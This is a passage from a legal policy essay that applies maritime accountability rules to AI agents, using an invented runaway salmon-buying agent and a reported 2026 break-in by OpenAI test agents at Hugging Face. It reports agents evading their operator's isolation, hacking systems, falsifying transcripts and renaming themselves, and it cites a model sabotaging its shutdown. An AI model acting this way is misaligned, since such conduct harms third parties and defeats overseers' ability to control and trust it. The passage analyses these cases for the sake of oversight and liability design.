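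If insurance pays the victim, the agent hardly needs to be a legal entity. The 1969 convention requires the tanker's owner to insure, without making the tanker a legal entity. A florist could likewise insure a registered agent, or post one of the bonds already proposed for registration schemes. A separate entity would then mainly help the owner, by limiting the owner's losses, and perhaps an insurer or trading partner who wants the agent's money and records kept apart from the rest of the florist's business.

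An ownerless agent is harder to insure because nobody is left to renew the policy. If it were a legal person, it might pay the premium from its own earnings, but an insurer would want a human it could call when something went wrong. A host could require proof of cover and switch the agent off the day the policy lapsed, but only if the agent was still running on the host's machines.

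## Applying the maritime tests to a deployed AI agent

Tarn Catering is an invented company that supplies meals to offices and hospitals. It runs 300 instances (separate running copies) of one purchasing agent at the same time, and each instance buys a single ingredient. The agent is built on another firm's model, and two Tarn employees supervise all 300 instances.

Instance 212 buys salmon, normally in one weekly order of about €40,000. One night the developer updates the model. The next morning a wholesaler emails to warn that salmon may run short, and instance 212 treats this as a reason to stock up. It places an order of the usual size with a new supplier every two minutes, using a few temporary agents it creates to help. Before Tarn can stop the buying, 40 suppliers have each accepted a €40,000 order. Tarn owes €1.6 million for fish that will spoil before the company can use or resell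 it, and has €900,000 in the bank.

Maritime law does not govern software, so the conclusions about Tarn are inferences by analogy, except where a named author supplies them.

### Independent craft or part of a larger system?

The case for classing a craft as a ship is stronger for a glider that spends months alone at sea than for a craft tethered by a cable. France's draft rules count a craft as part of its parent vessel if, among other things, it receives its commands from that vessel.

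Instance 212 is closer to a craft on a cable than to a lone glider, however much its software decides for itself. It chose the suppliers and when to buy without asking anybody, but it followed instructions that Tarn had written for all 300 instances, and it could pay only through Tarn's bank. If Tarn cut off the account, instance 212 could still write emails but could not pay for any fish.

The better candidate for the accountable unit is therefore the deployment, meaning all the agents that one deployer runs for one purpose under common instructions and limits. The definition of an AI agent in *Law at the Speed of AI* is broad enough to allow this, since it includes a system of several agents acting together. The answer would change if Tarn gave instance 212 its own bank account and trading name and let it write its own instructions.

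### Who was in command?

Tarn's rota assigns two employees to "monitor the agents" but makes neither responsible for instance 212. This arrangement would not be allowed for a cargo ship under the MASS Code, which requires one identifiable master at any time. Tarn could easily have made one of them responsible, but that would not have saved the money.

Each instance raises about one routine query a day, which takes three minutes to answer. The 300 queries fill 900 of the 960 minutes that the two employees work between them, so the alert about salmon has to wait.

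| Minutes since the buying began | Event | Orders placed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Monitoring software raises an alert | 10 | €400,000 |
| 65 | An employee opens the alert | 32 | €1,280,000 |
| 70 | The employee suspends instance 212 | 35 | €1,400,000 |
| 80 | An engineer cancels the helpers' payment keys | 40 | €1,600,000 |

If the employee had opened the alert at once and everything else had taken as long as it did, Tarn would have stopped the buying after 17 orders and owed €680,000, which it could have paid. The employee had full authority to intervene throughout but not enough time to use it. Remote masters face the same capability gap.

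Tarn's approval rule did not help either, because it required a manager's consent only for orders above €50,000, and every order was below that. A limit of €100,000 a day on total spending, enforced by the bank, would have blocked the third order. For an agent that acts every two minutes, command probably consists mostly of limits that somebody sets beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues similarly, from directors' duties, that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it.

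A separate fault appeared in the last ten minutes. Suspending instance 212 did not suspend its helpers, because each had its own payment key. The MASS Code calls for an override that does not depend on the system it overrides, and software can have such an override too. Nvidia announced a platform in September 2026 that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if the agent tries to leave its sandbox.

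### What takes the place of a disciplined crew?

Article 29 requires a crew under military discipline so that the people who use force at sea answer to a state. Tarn can train and dismiss its two supervisors. It has much less control over the developer's engineers, who changed the agent's behaviour overnight and owe Tarn only what their firm's contract requires. Tarn can delete instance 212, but a new copy would probably do the same thing after the next shortage warning.

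The software controls that Desai and Riedl recommend could replace discipline as a way to limit spending. But a spending limit would not have stopped instance 212 from sending the 40 suppliers false rumours about a rival caterer.

The overnight update is the weakest point in Tarn's arrangements. A shipowner would not accept a manager who replaced the whole crew between ports without telling the master. Tarn could insist on keeping the old version until it has tested the new one on a few hundred past emails, including some shortage warnings.

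Whether the developer should pay for a bad update depends largely on the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the European Union's 2024 product liability directive takes account of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. But the directive compensates individuals, so it would not cover Tarn's business losses.

### Marks and a register entry

Each supplier received an email from Tarn's purchasing address with Tarn's customer number on it. The supplier could see whom to invoice, but not that software had written the email or which of the 300 instances had sent it. A supplier can collect its money without knowing either, but Tarn's engineers need the instance number to find the helpers and work out whether instance 213, which buys cod, is about to do the same.

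Better marks would not have exposed the mistake, because every supplier saw one ordinary order from a genuine customer. A valid agent number on the email would only have made the order more convincing. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly points out that the protocols agents now use can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly gave it authority to act.

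Tarn is listed in a company register, but its purchasing agent probably isn't listed in any register. The AI AGENT Act pending in the US Senate would not change this, because it concerns consumer agents and would register their providers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that certification by a recognised body would create a presumption, rebuttable by evidence, that the provider had complied. Like a classification society's certificate for a ship, this certification would be useful evidence about the product but would not decide who pays for the salmon.

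If a legislature did require an entry, Tarn should answer for it, because Tarn chose the task, supplied the money and could shut the deployment down. The developer could answer for a separate entry on the model and keep a dated list of updates there. Making the developer answer for both would leave it responsible for deployments at thousands of businesses whose budgets it has never seen.

### What the three positions conclude

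Under the tool view, Tarn made 40 contracts and has to honour them. It cannot easily plead a mistake, because no supplier could have noticed one. Tarn may then have a claim against the developer.

Registering the agent without making it a legal person leaves Tarn as the debtor. The suppliers already know who Tarn is, so the identifier adds little for them. The registration schemes' other requirements would help more. An interlock could have enforced a daily limit before each order went out, and compulsory insurance would add money to the pool.

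If Tarn had put the agent into a legal entity of its own, the suppliers' contracts would be with that entity. Under the A-corp proposal in *How to Count AIs*, the entity could not argue in its defence that a helper had exceeded its authority, because the helper would not legally exist apart from the A-corp. But the proposal also gives the owners limited liability by default, while leaving room to revisit this if experience shows the need.

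The table assumes that the entity holds €200,000, that registration requires €250,000 of insurance against unpaid orders, that the entity has no other creditors, and that the developer pays nothing.

| Position | Who owes the money | Available to suppliers | Paid per euro owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of the deployer | Tarn | €900,000 | 56 cents |
| Registered unit without personhood | Tarn | €1,150,000 | 72 cents |
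| Legal entity with its own assets | The entity | €200,000 | 13 cents |

Other assumptions would give different figures, and a legislature could require the entity to carry the same insurance. The separate entity also helps Tarn's employees and lenders, because the business can survive a morning of heavy losses. But the fish suppliers, who thought they were selling to an established caterer, bear those losses instead. A careful supplier would ask Tarn to guarantee the entity's debts, which would remove most of Tarn's protection.

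### Model, instance, account or deployment?

A register could list several different things, and each would help in a different way.

| Unit | What it makes traceable | What a stop order would stop | What it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, but not which customer's agent acted | Every customer's agents on that model, apart from copies that others have downloaded | The developer's assets, if the law makes it liable |
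| Instance | The program that placed the orders, if Tarn kept logs | That program, but perhaps not its helpers | Nothing |
| Account | Whoever opened it | Everything that uses the account, related or not | Its balance and any credit |
| Deployment | Tarn, its instructions, the model version and all 300 instances | All of Tarn's automated buying | Tarn's assets and insurance |

The deployment seems the best unit for claims because claimants can trace it to a party that had control and may have money. The instance is still worth recording in the deployment's entry, much as a ship's papers list its boats, so that an engineer can stop the salmon instance without stopping the bread one. The model matters when a fault could affect many deployers, because Tarn can't warn other deployers' agents.

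*How to Count AIs* offers a test for choosing which unit to hold accountable when the purpose is to influence the AI itself. It imagines twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, since either will gladly take the blame for the other. The paper concludes that legal boundaries should follow the boundaries between sets of goals.

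In Tarn's case, the test also counts against treating the instance as the accountable unit. All 300 instances share a budget and instructions, so a penalty on instance 212 alone gives nobody a reason to change anything, while a penalty on Tarn does. This goes further than the paper, whose aim is to reach the AI as well as its owner.

The deployment has an obvious weakness as a unit, because Tarn could describe its system as one deployment or as 300. If penalties or insurance premiums depended on the number, it would pick whichever was cheaper. A registrar would need a rule, perhaps that agents with the same controller, instructions and budget count as one deployment. That rule would settle Tarn's case, but not the case of two companies whose agents share a budget for a joint project.

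### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

A ship's hull limits it to one place at a time, and a second ship is expensive and takes months to build. Tarn could start another 300 instances within hours. The number of instances is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a deployment can do, and its total spending power would probably be a better basis for insurance. France's proposed limit on the kinetic energy of small uncrewed craft follows similar reasoning.

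Updates have no good equivalent at sea either. *How to Count AIs* compares a gradually changing agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one at a time, and asks when the original has gone. Maritime registrars can leave that question unresolved because the number stays with the hull and a new plank rarely changes how a ship behaves. Tarn's update changed what the agent did with an email but left its name, login and instructions unchanged, so an entry without the model version would have described the wrong agent by the next morning.

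The helpers lasted little more than an hour. A lifeboat is still there when the investigator arrives, but a temporary agent may leave only a few lines in a log. The A-corp proposal would give each helper a digital token with narrow permissions, which an investigator could trace back through whoever issued it. That should work for payments, because the bank would demand a token, but not for break-ins, where the agent wouldn't have to present one.

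Shipping also has flag states, which UNCLOS requires to inspect their ships and investigate serious accidents. Suppose Tarn is in Ireland, the developer is in California, the servers are in Finland and the suppliers are spread across six countries. Each government may have some power over part of the system, but no treaty makes any of them responsible for the whole. A private registry could record all the parts but could not send an inspector or prosecute anyone.

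Finally, an AI agent might resist suspension, whereas only the crew could resist the arrest of a ship. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Some models resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. The experiment was designed to look for this behaviour, so it does not show that a purchasing agent would resist suspension, but it is still a reason to put the off-switch where the agent cannot access it.

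### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In August, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

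Officials have counted the attackers differently. A letter to OpenAI from several states, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), refers to "OpenAI's agent", as if there were only one. The office's news release describes an experimental model and a "powerful tool" that the company let loose. California describes hundreds of individual agents and calls their work "OpenAI's attack".

California was able to identify defendants despite the disagreement over numbers. It sued on 16 November 2026, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties whom the plaintiff cannot yet name. None of the Does can be an AI agent because, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out, AI agents are not legal persons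 in any jurisdiction.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack foreseeable. The state calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Because the case concerns what the company did, it can go ahead without a decision on whether there was one attacker or 700.

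#### Would registration have helped?

Hadfield and colleagues use the incident to argue for agent identifiers. They accept that investigators eventually traced these agents to OpenAI, but warn that a malicious deployer might hide its involvement next time. Their argument therefore applies more to future attacks than to this one.

An identifier might have shown where the agents came from a few days sooner. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. However, a public register would probably have done little to help Hugging Face during the attack, since the agents got in partly with stolen credentials.

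Reliable numbering inside OpenAI could have been more useful afterwards. METR found that agents chose their own names, and one picked a new name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task. Agents had also made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. An agent can change a name it gave itself, just as a crew can repaint the name on a ship's stern. Investigators need something more like the IMO number, kept in records that the agents cannot alter. This is an inference from METR's findings, and a developer could act on it without any new legal status for agents.

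#### What might separate status have obscured?

The agents had a loose chain of command. METR estimates that one agent, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of the assignments that agents gave one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. If agents were legal persons, this one would look like the commanding officer, and OpenAI would have good reason to argue this. But the agent had no money to compensate Hugging Face, and deleting it would not improve OpenAI's monitoring.

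An A-corp would raise a different problem. Agents that break into a server would presumably not present the A-corp's digital certificate, so on a literal reading of *How to Count AIs*, the A-corp would have done nothing. Victims would still have a claim under the paper's proposal, because anyone who negligently created the harmful system would be liable, which brings the case back to OpenAI, where California started.

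Separate status might matter more under laws that require intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the main American anti-hacking statute when the intruder is an autonomous agent. It notes that Anthropic disclosed similar intrusions by its own models into three organisations' systems. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms have noted that no court has decided how to find intent when a program rather than a human breaks in.

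A rule like the one in Delaware's draft, which presumes that a company's AI agent intended what it did, would fill that gap. But it would help Hugging Face only if the presumption applied to a company with money. If it applied to a thinly funded entity that held the agents, that entity could be guilty while its parent company pleaded ignorance. A legislature could avoid this by presuming the deployer's intent directly, though that would be harsh on a deployer that had taken every reasonable precaution. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that ignorance will become harder to plead in negligence cases anyway. It argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put every deployer on notice, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

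#### Who investigates?

There was no flag state to hold an inquiry into the break-in. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR found OpenAI forthcoming and disclosed where OpenAI had limited what METR could publish.

California subpoenaed OpenAI, but alleges in its complaint that the company produced little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A register of deployments could create a duty to investigate such incidents if the law required deployers to report every loss of control and gave a public body the power to inspect the original records. Registering each agent would not have created that duty.
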